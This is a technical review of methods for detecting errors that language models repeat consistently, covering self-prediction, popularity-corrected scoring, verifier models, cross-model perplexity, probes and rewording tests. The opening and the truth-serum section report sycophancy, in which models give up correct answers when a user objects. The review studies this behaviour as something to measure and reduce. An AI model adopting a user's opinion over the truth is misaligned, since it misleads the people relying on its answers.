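Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict how often they would do things such as give up a correct answer when a user objects. With only a description of the situation, predicted and actual rates had an average correlation of 0.04. With the exact test questions, it rose to 0.24. But asking the models about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves gave 0.28, and averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. When the task was to predict which subjects a model does well in, its own predictions reached 0.43 and the other models' average reached 0.62. The predictions evidently reflected some information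 about AI systems in general, but little that was specific to the model making them.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports more self-knowledge on narrower tasks, such as predicting a particular word of the model's next reply. On average, models predicted their own outputs better than other models did. In one task, similar to forecasting answer shares, the researchers had each model reason through an ethical dilemma ten times, recorded how often it chose each option, and asked it to predict the result without reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its choices after reasoning than its immediate answers were.

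The two studies can both be right, because predicting one's next words is a different task from predicting how often one will give in to pressure. Neither result is encouraging for the surprisingly popular rule, since better self-prediction shrinks the gap the rule relies on and worse self-prediction makes it noisier. Ethical dilemmas have no answer key, so the GPT-5.2 result can't show whether the model's forecasting errors are larger when its answers are wrong.

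### Comparing an answer with its general popularity

An older method avoids self-prediction by comparing the model's probabilities under two prompts. Naman Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, gave each candidate answer the score

P(answer | question) / P(answer | "?")

The numerator is the probability of the answer after the question, and the denominator is its probability after a bare question mark. The denominator replaces the predicted share and roughly measures how common the answer is in general.

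The score is closely related to pointwise mutual information, a standard measure in linguistics of how strongly two pieces of text go together:

ln [P(answer, question) / (P(answer) × P(question))] = ln [P(answer | question) / P(answer)]

If the probability after "?" is a good estimate of P(answer), Goel's score and this measure rank answers in the same order.

One of Goel's examples asks which Dutch city is the seat of government. Amsterdam is the more famous city, but the answer is The Hague. Some invented probabilities show how the score can help and how it can fail:

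| Answer | Probability after the question | Probability after "?" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 |
| The Hague | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 |
| Zwolle | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 40 |

The score corrects for Amsterdam's fame and ranks The Hague above Amsterdam. But it also favours any obscure answer that the question makes somewhat more probable, so here it ranks Zwolle first.

Goel tested four GPT-2 models and three LLaMA-2 models, all without post-training, by having them choose from TruthfulQA's lists of true and false answers. Choosing the highest score instead of the most probable answer raised accuracy for every model. The largest gain was 24 percentage points, from 34% to 58% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. (The paper's text credits this gain to the 70-billion-parameter model, but its table shows 21 points there.)

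Much of the gain came from raising accuracy to the level of random guessing. The lists contain 7.6 answers on average, of which about 3.5 are true, so a random pick would be right roughly 46% of the time. All seven models scored below that when they chose the most probable answer. With the new score, the GPT-2 models reached 50–52% and the LLaMA-2 models 58–59%.

Some of the gain also has explanations other than a correction for popular misconceptions:

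- Long answers have low probabilities because each extra token multiplies in another number below one. Dividing by the answer's general probability cancels much of this penalty. Simply adjusting for length brought the LLaMA-2 models to 51–55%, within four to seven points of Goel's score, but it hardly helped GPT-2.
- Almost ignoring the question, and choosing whichever answer was least probable in general, could also do well on TruthfulQA. Goel noted this and warned that it would fail elsewhere.
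- A model may split its probability among several wordings of the same idea. The score can correct for this even if no misconception is involved. It raised accuracy by five to nine points on StoryCloze, where the task is to choose the more sensible ending to a short story.

The score did little harm on StoryCloze or on COPA, a test of cause and effect, so it doesn't just reverse the model's choices. On TruthfulQA, it corrected 313 of the 536 wrong answers from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 but made 120 of its 281 right answers wrong. Accuracy rose from 4% to 74% on questions about commonly confused people but fell from 75% to 8% on questions about misinformation. In many of the categories where the score did badly, the answer marked correct was "I have no comment", which gets a low score because it is about equally probable after any question. The score also did badly on tautologies, because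 a denial such as "No, all real numbers are not real numbers" is improbable after the question but even more improbable without it, and so gets a high score.

In a later paper, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) measured popularity outside the model, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how well known each option in a multiple-choice question was. They then reduced the probability of popular options, using a small set of questions with known answers to set the strength of the correction. Across eight open models, the correction raised accuracy by an average of 27.6 points when all three wrong options were more popular than the right one, but by only 2.2 points when the right option was the most popular.

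The larger gain is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that always picked the least popular option would have scored 100% on those questions. Using popular wrong options also had little effect on the accuracy of some open models. Llama-3-8B got 44.9% right with randomly chosen wrong options and 45.5% with popular ones. But accuracy fell from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Current models may therefore be more likely to choose a wrong answer when it is popular, but the researchers could not test the correction on them because it requires token probabilities.

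### Training a model with the truth serum

Comparing answers with predictions can also provide a training signal. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy used the Bayesian truth serum to make a model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to adopt the user's opinion. They trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 800 true-or-false questions, each with a user's opinion attached. For each question, the model wrote 64 responses, each containing an answer and a prediction of what percentage of people would say "true". They used the truth serum to score each response against all 64, including itself, and training made the higher-scoring responses more likely.

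On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user expressed an opinion fell from 23% to 4% after training. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without it fell by two points, which could easily be chance. The training therefore seems to have helped the model keep the answers it already gave when no opinion was present, rather than teaching it new facts.

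Which answer the reward favours still depends on the predictions. Suppose the user says "false", and 40 of the 64 responses answer "true" while 24 give in and answer "false". If every response predicts a 50% share for "true", the information score is ln(0.625/0.5) = 0.22 for "true" and ln(0.375/0.5) = −0.29 for "false". If every response predicts 80%, the scores are −0.25 and 0.63, so the information score favours giving in. If every response predicts exactly 62.5%, both scores are zero.

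Mytsyk and colleagues assume that predictions never become exact, because a model can't observe the distribution of its answers while producing a single response. Under this assumption, they prove that an honest answer gets a higher reward than a sycophantic one, averaged over questions, if the group is large enough. They do not prove that training on this reward must reduce sycophancy, and they acknowledge that the reward can favour sycophancy until the predictions improve.

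They also tried parts of the reward separately and compared it with other peer prediction methods. The table gives changes in percentage points when the trained model only had to answer, without predicting:

| Training reward | Answers changed by the user's opinion | Accuracy with the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19 | +13 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
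| Correct answers | −18 | +17 |
| Peer truth serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust truth serum | +11 | −13 |
| Robust truth serum with a fixed budget | 0 | −5 |

The peer truth serum requires no predictions. It rewards a response for matching another one, and the reward is larger if the model has rarely given that answer before. The robust truth serum has stronger theoretical guarantees for small groups, but it failed here whether or not the total reward was fixed.

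Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that giving rarer answers a larger reward reduces sycophancy. The second row of the table is hard to reconcile with this, because a response's own answer affects its prediction score only through its small effect on the group total. They suggest that the prompt may have helped by telling the model that it would be rewarded for answers more common than expected. The robust versions may also have failed because their scores are noisier. Since each version was trained only once, the experiment doesn't settle the question.

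The benefit did not extend to every model either. On the same true-or-false questions, sycophancy barely changed in Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of similar size. It fell in Phi-3, but the researchers had to use the correct answers to choose a saved version of the model by hand, because their automatic rule selected one that always gave the same response. A conventional method, training on labelled examples with made-up user opinions, reduced SmolLM3's sycophancy slightly more with about one eightieth of the computation.

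None of this would remove a consistent error, because if all 64 responses give the same wrong answer, they all get the same information score and the reward can't favour a different answer. Mytsyk and colleagues say that their reward would preserve the error in a model whose beliefs were wrong. The method is useful when a model gives a worse answer than it otherwise would, as in sycophancy.

### Asking whether the answer is true

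A simpler form of self-assessment, P(True), worked well on ordinary questions in Cho and colleagues' tests but was no better than guessing on misconceptions. It also did poorly in a newer test on a small model, even though the questions were not selected for misconceptions. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.47 for P(True) with Qwen3-1.7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with up to ten options. Of the quarter of answers that the model rated most likely to be true, 32% were right, compared with 35% of all answers.

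The researchers describe P(True) as anti-correlated with correctness. That seems too strong, because averaging it over eight samples raised the AUROC to 0.61, so the ratings contained some information. The researchers also set the temperature to 1.5, which produces unusually erratic answers. But the spread of answers within each group of eight samples did better, with an AUROC of 0.70, and didn't require asking the model another question.

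A model can also judge its chances of success before it answers. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, asked models to decide whether to solve a problem themselves or pass it to a stronger system. They scored the decisions by macro F1, which gives equal weight to both kinds of decision and is 1 when every decision is correct. With prompting alone, Qwen3-4B scored 0.51 on mathematics. Training it with reinforcement learning to predict whether its own attempts would succeed raised the score to 0.80. Self-agreement scored 0.78, but required the model to solve each problem five times first.

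This training has an advantage over prompting because it uses the right answers. Yang and colleagues had the untrained model attempt each training problem five times, and labelled any problem it always got wrong as one to pass on, however consistent its answers were. The model could in principle learn from these labels to recognise the kinds of question on which it makes consistent errors. The reported scores cover all errors together, so they don't show whether it did. On science questions the trained model scored only 0.64.

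### Overturning a majority from samples alone

Several recent methods look for a correct minority by using more than the count of final answers. *Believe Your Model* (2026) filters out samples whose confidence looks suspicious before taking a vote. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) uses the length of the reasoning, because longer reasoning is often less accurate. Both methods need wrong samples to differ measurably from right ones.

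Sakai and colleagues tested a more elaborate method on 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions:

1. They drew 128 samples per question from Qwen3-1.7B and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group voted for its most common answer.
2. Each group kept part of its vote for its own answer. The more the group's samples agreed, the larger that part was.
3. It passed the rest to other groups, giving more to those whose written reasoning was similar.
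4. Those groups divided what they received in the same way, until all the votes had settled on answers.

On one philosophy question, ten groups chose the wrong answer and six chose the right one. The ten had reached their answer by unrelated arguments, while the six had reasoned alike. Enough of the majority's weight shifted to the minority that the right answer won by 8.94 votes to 7.06.

A simplified version shows when this happens. Suppose k groups choose one answer and a smaller number m choose another, with n groups in total. Let a be the share of a vote that the majority's groups keep, and l the share of what they pass on that goes to the minority. Let b and s be the corresponding shares for the minority. The minority wins if

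n × [l(1 − a)/a − s(1 − b)/b] > k − m

In the philosophy question, the left side is 5.4 and the right side is 4. The condition correctly predicted the full method's outcome on 96.5% of the contested questions where one of the two leading answers won. But the condition does not depend on which answer is true. On an engineering question, seven groups chose the right answer and seven chose the same wrong one. The groups that were wrong agreed more strongly among themselves, and the wrong answer won. Reversing the weights would have corrected the result, but without the correct answers, the researchers found no reliable way to tell when to reverse them.

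Overall accuracy was 40.7% with a majority vote and 42.2% with the new method. The new method was right on 366 questions that the vote got wrong, and wrong on 185 that the vote got right. But the comparison counted every tied vote as an error for the majority, while the new method breaks ties. If the right answer was in a two-way tie on 362 questions, breaking those ties by coin toss would, on average, have produced the same net gain of 181. A fair comparison would break the majority's ties too.

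The method is also weakest where errors are most consistent. It never overturned an answer that at least 12 of the 16 groups chose. On 55% of questions no group chose the right answer, so selecting among the groups' answers could not have found it. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) makes the more general point that if the samples don't vary enough, no method of choosing among them does better than taking one at random.

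Training can remove this variation. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model is trained on questions without known answers and rewarded for matching its own majority answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this rewards the mistake when the majority is wrong. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the right answer can remain a sizeable minority early in training and then disappear. An error that varied at first can thus become consistent. The proposed remedy is to give small rewards to minority answers that still appear often enough, which keeps them available for a later check but doesn't identify which is right.

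## Can a second model catch an error that the first repeats?

A second model can catch an error that the first repeats if it doesn't make the same mistake. In published tests, adding a second model usually improves error detection. But the second model is often the more accurate of the two, so it can be hard to tell whether the improvement comes from the detection method or from the second model's higher accuracy.

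### Three ways to use a verifier

A verifier model can check another model's answer in three ways:

- The verifier answers the question itself, and a program flags the first model's answer if the two differ.
- The verifier reads the question followed by the first model's answer, and a program records how probable the verifier finds each token of that answer. The verifier writes nothing.
- The verifier reads the same text, and a probe trained on labelled answers scores its hidden state.

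Gorbett and Jana developed the second approach. Their main measure, cross-model perplexity, is

CMP = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)), summed over the T tokens of the answer

Here x is the question, yₜ is the t-th token of the first model's answer, and p is the probability the verifier assigns. A perplexity of 1 means that the verifier gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 10 means that the tokens' probabilities had a geometric mean of 1/10, the same as if each token had been one of ten equally likely options.

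In one of their examples, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Suppose the verifier reads the year one digit at a time and gives the first three digits probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98. For the last digit, it gives 0.95 to "1", 0.04 to "2" and 0.01 to "5". The perplexity of "1942" is (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.04)^(−1/4), or 2.26, while the correct "1941" scores 1.02. The calculation doesn't use Llama's confidence, so the answer looks equally suspect whether Llama gives it in half its samples or in all of them.

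A companion measure, cross-model entropy, averages the verifier's entropy over the same positions. It shows how uncertain the verifier is, regardless of which token the first model chose. In the example, the verifier's entropy at the last digit is only 0.22 nats, because the verifier puts most of its probability on 1941. Cross-model entropy can therefore miss an error even when the verifier gives that error a low probability. It works best when questions that are hard for one model are also hard for the other.

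### Results for perplexity and entropy

Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, pairing each model with a verifier that was at least as accurate. Across 15 pairs on MMLU, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. In the best pair, where Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-3-7B, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.90, while OLMo's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing.

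The average gain depends heavily on which models gave the answers. In six of the 15 pairs, the first model was OLMo or the tiny Gemma-3-270M, and neither model's own entropy was any use on these questions. In the other nine pairs, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.72 and the first model's own entropy averaged 0.65. That difference of 0.07 is about half the overall gain.

The next table covers only pairs in which the verifier's accuracy exceeded the first model's by more than five percentage points. TriviaQA appears twice, once with a passage containing the answer and once without.

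| Mean AUROC | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Comparing the verifier's own answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

On TriviaQA, the first model's own signal was often better than cross-model perplexity. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Llama-3-8B with the passage supplied, Llama's own entropy scored 0.86 and cross-model perplexity scored 0.77. When Llama-3-8B checked Qwen2.5-7B without the passage, the scores were 0.82 and 0.75.

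The worst case was Qwen2.5-7B checking Mistral-7B, which was almost equally accurate. Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85, while cross-model perplexity scored 0.42. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to shared gaps in knowledge, but the wording or length of the answers is a more likely cause. A shared gap should make the signal uninformative, with a score near 0.5, rather than reverse it. Mistral's perplexity on its own answers scored even lower, at 0.30, so its right answers tended to have higher perplexity than its wrong ones even without a second model. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that perplexity can penalise an unexpected phrasing of a correct answer.

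Comparing the verifier's own answer with the first model's did at least as well as the other cross-model methods on every set of questions, and much better on GSM8K. With the other methods, the verifier reads a finished GSM8K solution, and its probability for each token depends on the tokens before it. After a wrong step, it may assign a fairly high probability to the wrong result that follows. A verifier that solves the problem itself never reads the wrong step.

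Perplexity is supposed to save computation, since reading an answer takes less than writing one. It saves little on MMLU, where an answer is a single letter. Once the verifier has read the question, it has computed a probability for each letter, which also shows which answer it prefers. Reading would save much more computation on GSM8K, but there perplexity is a poor substitute for a second solution.

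Asking the verifier directly whether the answer was correct worked badly. The probability it gave to "yes" had a mean AUROC of 0.51 to 0.53 on MMLU and both versions of TriviaQA.

These tests count all errors together, so they don't show how many consistent errors each method catches. Gorbett and Jana provide some indirect evidence. They used Llama-3-8B as the verifier for OLMo's MMLU answers and grouped the answers by which of the two models was right. Mean cross-model perplexity was about nine times higher when only OLMo was wrong than in the other cases, which include the questions that both models got wrong. Perplexity therefore picked out the errors that the verifier didn't share, although OLMo's own entropy was about the same in every case.

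### A probe on the verifier

Tan and colleagues tested consistent errors separately. They trained one probe on the first model's hidden states and another on the verifier's as it read the same answer. The combined suspicion score is

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × verifier's probe

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and the researchers chose the value that worked best on labelled validation questions. If the first model's probe scores an answer at 0.2, the verifier's probe scores it at 0.9, and λ is 0.5, the combined score is 0.55.

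Adding a probe on Qwen2.5-14B raised the AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's consistent errors on SciQ from 0.79 to 0.87. AUROC rose in all eight combinations of model and dataset, by 0.01 to 0.08. Training the probes on one dataset and testing them on the other produced larger gains, of 0.05 to 0.10. A second model therefore made up for some of the probes' weakness on unfamiliar questions.

In all these comparisons, the verifier was larger than the model it checked. A separate test tried different verifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors. The probe on Qwen2.5-7B alone scored 0.825.

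| Verifier | Best λ | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

When Qwen2.5-72B is the verifier, it receives all the weight, so the hidden states of the model that made the error add nothing. This is the expected result if the larger model can simply answer more of the questions correctly.

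The small verifiers are harder to explain that way. A 3-billion-parameter Llama presumably knows less science than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, but adding it still raised the score by 0.02. It did slightly better than Qwen2.5-14B, which reached 0.840 on the same task. This suggests that a verifier from another model family can help without being more knowledgeable. However, the gains are small, and two probes may do better than one just because averaging reduces noise. Adding a second probe on the same model would test for that.

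The probes may also be learning which kinds of questions the first model tends to get wrong, rather than whether an answer is true, because both train on labelled answers from that model. This would explain why a 3-billion-parameter verifier scores almost as well as the model's own hidden states. A probe that reads only the question would show how much of the score comes from this. *Too Consistent to Detect* doesn't report either control. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) extends cross-model probing to individual tokens to find where a false passage starts and how far it continues.

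### Detecting errors or knowing more

If the verifier is much better than the first model, the user could just take its answers. OLMo got 56% of the MMLU questions right and Qwen2.5-7B got 72%. Comparing their answers detected OLMo's errors with an AUROC of 0.81. One way to get all three figures from 1,000 questions is:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 500 |
| Only OLMo right | 60 |
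| Only Qwen right | 220 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 120 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 100 |

OLMo and Qwen disagree on 380 questions, which include 320 of OLMo's 440 errors (73%). They agree on 500 of OLMo's 560 right answers (89%). For a yes-or-no signal like this one, AUROC is the average of those two percentages, or 81%. Yet a user who just took Qwen's answers would get 720 questions right without any error detection.

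Disagreement would still be useful to that user. In this example, Qwen is right on 81% of the questions where the models agree and 58% of those where they disagree, so OLMo's answers help find Qwen's errors even though OLMo is the weaker model. Checking a strong model with a weaker one is a better test of detection than the reverse, because taking the better model's answers can't produce the same benefit. Gorbett and Jana did not run this test, since their verifiers were never the weaker model.

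The highest scores come from pairs of models with very unequal accuracy. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 90% of problems and a 1-billion-parameter Llama on 37%. Comparing their answers detected Llama's errors with an AUROC of 0.985, but Qwen was right so often that its answers were almost an answer key.

Gorbett and Jana also used cross-model perplexity for routing, passing the most suspect questions to the verifier to answer. They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this closed, averaged over every possible share of questions passed on. On MMLU, it closed 80% of the gap on average, compared with 55% for the first model's own entropy. They put random routing at zero on this scale, but their formula gives 50%, because passing on a random share of the questions closes the same share of the gap, and those shares average 50%. Routing by the first model's entropy was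 therefore barely better than chance, while routing by perplexity was much better.

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found in *Verify when Uncertain* that comparing Llama-3-70B's TriviaQA answers with a weaker model's improved the detection of Llama's errors. For example, when asked who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)", Llama named Elkie Brooks in nine of ten samples and Chris Rea, the correct answer, in one. The weaker model, Mixtral, named Chris Rea all ten times. Mixtral caught the error because it knew this fact, so a verifier that is weaker overall can still know the answer to a question the stronger model gets wrong. But a user who saw only the disagreement would not know which model to believe.

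### Models of similar size

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, removed most of the difference in ability by comparing five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. They calculated two averages for each question:

- the dissimilarity between pairs of the first model's own answers, a
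- the dissimilarity between the first model's answers and those of the comparison models, b

They call a the aleatoric uncertainty, b − a the epistemic uncertainty, and their sum the total uncertainty. The sum is just b.

Suppose dissimilarity is 0 for answers with the same meaning and 1 for any others, although the study used a continuous measure of similarity. If the first model repeats one wrong answer and three of four comparison models consistently give different answers, a is 0, while b and the gap b − a are both 0.75. If all four comparison models repeat the same wrong answer, a, b and the gap are all 0. If all the answers differ, within and between models, a and b are both 1 and the gap is 0. The gap is therefore useful mainly when the first model agrees with itself, and it detects varying errors poorly.

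The results fit this description. Hamidieh and colleagues pooled questions from ten tasks and found that, among the 5% of answers with the lowest a, the gap was significantly larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Pooling could exaggerate this difference if some tasks are both harder and more likely to produce disagreement, but the third of answers with the lowest a showed a similar pattern within individual tasks. The paper does not report how many of these errors a threshold would catch.

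Over all errors, b had a higher mean AUROC than a on every task. It scored 0.73 against 0.58 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 0.82 against 0.77 on TriviaQA. The practical gains were smaller. When the system declined to answer the most doubtful 20% of questions, accuracy on the rest was 69.2% with b and 66.2% with a on HotpotQA, and 70.2% with b and 69.0% with a on TriviaQA.

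Taking more samples from the first model did not eliminate the difference. On TriviaQA, going from 5 to 20 samples raised the AUROC of a by 0.01 to 0.06, to between 0.71 and 0.84. One sample from each of the five models gave 0.84 to 0.93. In the paper's main results for the same questions, b was somewhat lower, at 0.78 to 0.90, and each result rests on only 100 prompts, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Its direction is what one would expect if the first model repeats its errors.

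Weaker comparison models also helped. When Qwen2.5-32B was compared with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, b still detected errors on TriviaQA better than a did. This is the best evidence that the value of disagreement does not come only from a stronger model's knowledge.

On TruthfulQA, however, b scored only 0.56 and a scored 0.53. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of valid answers, which makes models differ even when they are right. Shared misconceptions would also lower the score, because models that repeat the same popular falsehood don't disagree. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, but disagreement was of little use on these questions, which were designed to elicit learned falsehoods.

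### Calling the verifier only when uncertain

Running a second model on every question is expensive, especially if it is the larger one. Xue and colleagues therefore proposed a two-stage policy:

1. Sample ten answers from the first model and calculate their average dissimilarity.
2. Accept the answer if the dissimilarity is below a lower threshold, and reject it if it is above an upper one.
3. If it lies between the thresholds, sample ten answers from the verifier. Accept the first model's answer only if the two sets are similar enough.

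The policy skips the verifier when the first model's answers are most consistent, so it can miss an error that the model repeats. Llama's answers about the song had an average dissimilarity of 0.18. With a lower threshold of 0.2, the system would accept Elkie Brooks without consulting Mixtral. With a lower threshold of 0.1, it would call Mixtral, find a dissimilarity of 0.92 between the two models' answers, and almost certainly reject the answer. If Llama had named Elkie Brooks all ten times, the dissimilarity would have been close to zero, and the system would have accepted the error at either threshold.

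Xue and colleagues acknowledge that highly consistent answers are likely, but not certain, to be right. Their algorithm allows a lower threshold so small that even the most consistent answers go to the verifier. They chose thresholds on labelled questions, so some of their settings may have done this. Hamidieh and colleagues still criticise the general policy for treating consistent answers as reliable, because their own results show that a second model separates right from wrong answers best when the first model is consistent.

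Checking only some questions also brought just a modest reduction in verifier calls. With Llama-3-70B as the verifier, checking every question raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 on three datasets. Keeping 70% of that gain required calling the verifier on 40% to 49% of questions, and keeping 95% required calling it on 72% to 87%.

Another part of the study supports using a second model. Xue and colleagues trained a small neural network on right and wrong answers to find the best possible use of the similarities between one model's samples. The network barely outperformed the best existing consistency checks. It did better when it also used the samples' similarities to a verifier's answers, and a simple weighted average of the two kinds of dissimilarity came close to this better result.

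### The limit set by shared errors

Suppose the second model gives the same wrong answer on a fraction s of the first model's consistent errors. The two models agree on those questions, so comparing their answers can catch at most a fraction 1 − s of the consistent errors. If s = 0.25, that is at most 75 out of 100.

The earlier recall formula can include this. If c is the consistent share of all errors, r is the share of varying errors that a consistency check flags, and the system compares every consistent answer with the second model's, then

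recall = (1 − c) × r + c × (1 − s)

With c = 0.4, r = 0.8 and s = 0.25, recall is 78%, compared with 48% for the consistency check alone.

The second model will also disagree with some right answers. In the earlier example, a model is unanimous on 800 of 1,000 questions, and 760 of those answers are right and 40 wrong. Consulting a second model only on the 200 divided answers catches none of the 40. Consulting it on the 800 unanimous ones catches 30 if s is 0.25. If it also disagrees with 10% of the right answers, it raises 76 false alarms, so only 28% of the flagged answers are wrong. The remaining 694 answers contain 10 errors, which lowers the error rate from 5% to 1.4%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how easily the user can resolve 106 disagreements.

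A more accurate verifier doesn't necessarily repeat a smaller share, s, of the first model's consistent errors. It gets more of the questions right, but published data on overlapping errors suggest that accurate models are more likely to choose the same wrong answer when both err. Suppose a weaker verifier is right on 40% of the questions that the first model consistently gets wrong, and repeats the first model's answer on half of the rest. Then s is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A stronger verifier that is right on 60% and repeats the error on three quarters of the rest also has an s of 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3.

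Adding more verifiers and flagging any disagreement can lower the number of missed errors, but never below the number that all the models share. It also causes more false alarms. If three verifiers each independently disagree with 10% of correct answers, together they would flag 27% of them.

This limit strictly applies only to comparing answers. A verifier that prefers the same wrong answer may be less confident in it than in right answers, and cross-model perplexity could detect the difference. A probe can also find some signs of error in a model that repeats the mistake, as the probes on single models did. But neither method improves on comparing answers if the verifier is as confident in the misconception as in true claims and its hidden states don't distinguish the two.

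It therefore makes sense to choose a verifier unlike the first model. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied this with 37 models and nine sets of problems. Each verifier reasoned about a proposed solution and judged it correct or incorrect. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Verifiers from another model family generally helped more than models checking themselves or others in their own family. Post-training for reasoning widened the difference by making models better at checking solutions from other families but more likely to accept their own mistakes.

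Lu and colleagues measured a verifier's benefit as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the first model's accuracy. Suppose the first model is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Accepted answers are then right 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12) = 82% of the time, a gain of 22 points. If a verifier more similar to the first model still accepts 90% of right answers but accepts 60% of wrong ones, the gain is only 9 points.

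This measure estimates the accuracy of a system that resamples the first model until the verifier accepts an answer. Such a system can't correct a consistent error, because the verifier can only keep rejecting the same answer until the system stops sampling.

Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics and logic than on factual recall. A Sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find. Checking a fact, however, takes roughly the same knowledge as recalling it, so a verifier that has never learned who first sang a song has nothing to check the answer against.

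## Can changed questions or outside evidence reveal a consistent error?

Changing a question can reveal a consistent error if the user can calculate how the right answer should change. Rewording the question is a weaker test, because a false belief tends to produce the same answer in any wording. Documents, program runs and other evidence from outside the model can also expose consistent errors, but only if the model's mistake hasn't affected that evidence.

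### Same answer or a known change

A rewording test changes something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the phrasing of a question or the colours of a chart, and checks that the answer stays the same. A known-change test changes something that should shift the answer by a definite amount, and checks for that shift. Neither test requires knowing the right answer, because each compares the model's new answer with what its original answer implies.

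Suppose a chart shows a bar worth 40 next to a bar worth 30, and a model is asked for the height of the taller bar. The table shows three stable errors the model could make. The expected answers are calculated from the model's original answer.

| Stable error | Original | New colours | All values doubled | 20 added to all values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 10 too high | 50 | 50 (passes) | 90, expected 100 (fails) | 70, expected 70 (passes) |
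| Reads 1.5 times too high | 60 | 60 (passes) | 120, expected 120 (passes) | 90, expected 80 (fails) |
| Reads the neighbouring bar | 30 | 30 (passes) | 60, expected 60 (passes) | 50, expected 50 (passes) |

The rewording test catches none of the three errors. The two known-change tests together catch the numerical errors, but neither catches a model that reads the wrong bar.

Most factual questions have no such calculable change. If a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, this implies nothing about what it should say for New Zealand. Negation is an exception, since a model that accepts a statement should reject its opposite. Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, had models restate their own answers, write negations of them, and judge each statement separately. On a revised version of TruthfulQA,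 this caught 46% of GPT-4o's wrong answers, compared with 22% for SelfCheckGPT, and raised proportionally fewer false alarms. The comparison may be unfair to SelfCheckGPT, which relies on variation between samples, because the paper reports running all models at a temperature of 0.1, at which samples hardly vary. A model with a coherent misconception will still pass the negation check, because it will accept "Sydney is the capital" and reject "Sydney is not the capital".

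### SAC3

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to go beyond resampling, combined rewording with a second model. In one example, GPT-3.5 repeatedly denied that 3691 is prime, giving 7 and 13 as divisors, but correctly said yes when the question was reworded as "Is the number 3691 prime?"

The method has GPT-3.5 write ten equivalent versions of a question and answer each one. A second model answers the original question and the new versions. A program counts how many of these question-and-answer pairs differ in meaning from the original question and answer. It compares whole pairs because "no" to one wording can mean the same as "yes" to another.

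The table gives AUROCs for two sets of 250 questions. The second model was Guanaco, an open model with 33 billion parameters.

| Method | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same question | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Rewording | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Second model | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Rewording and second model | 0.870 | 0.772 |

Rewording added about 0.07 on both sets. Adding the second model to it brought a further 0.06 on HotpotQA and nothing on Natural Questions.

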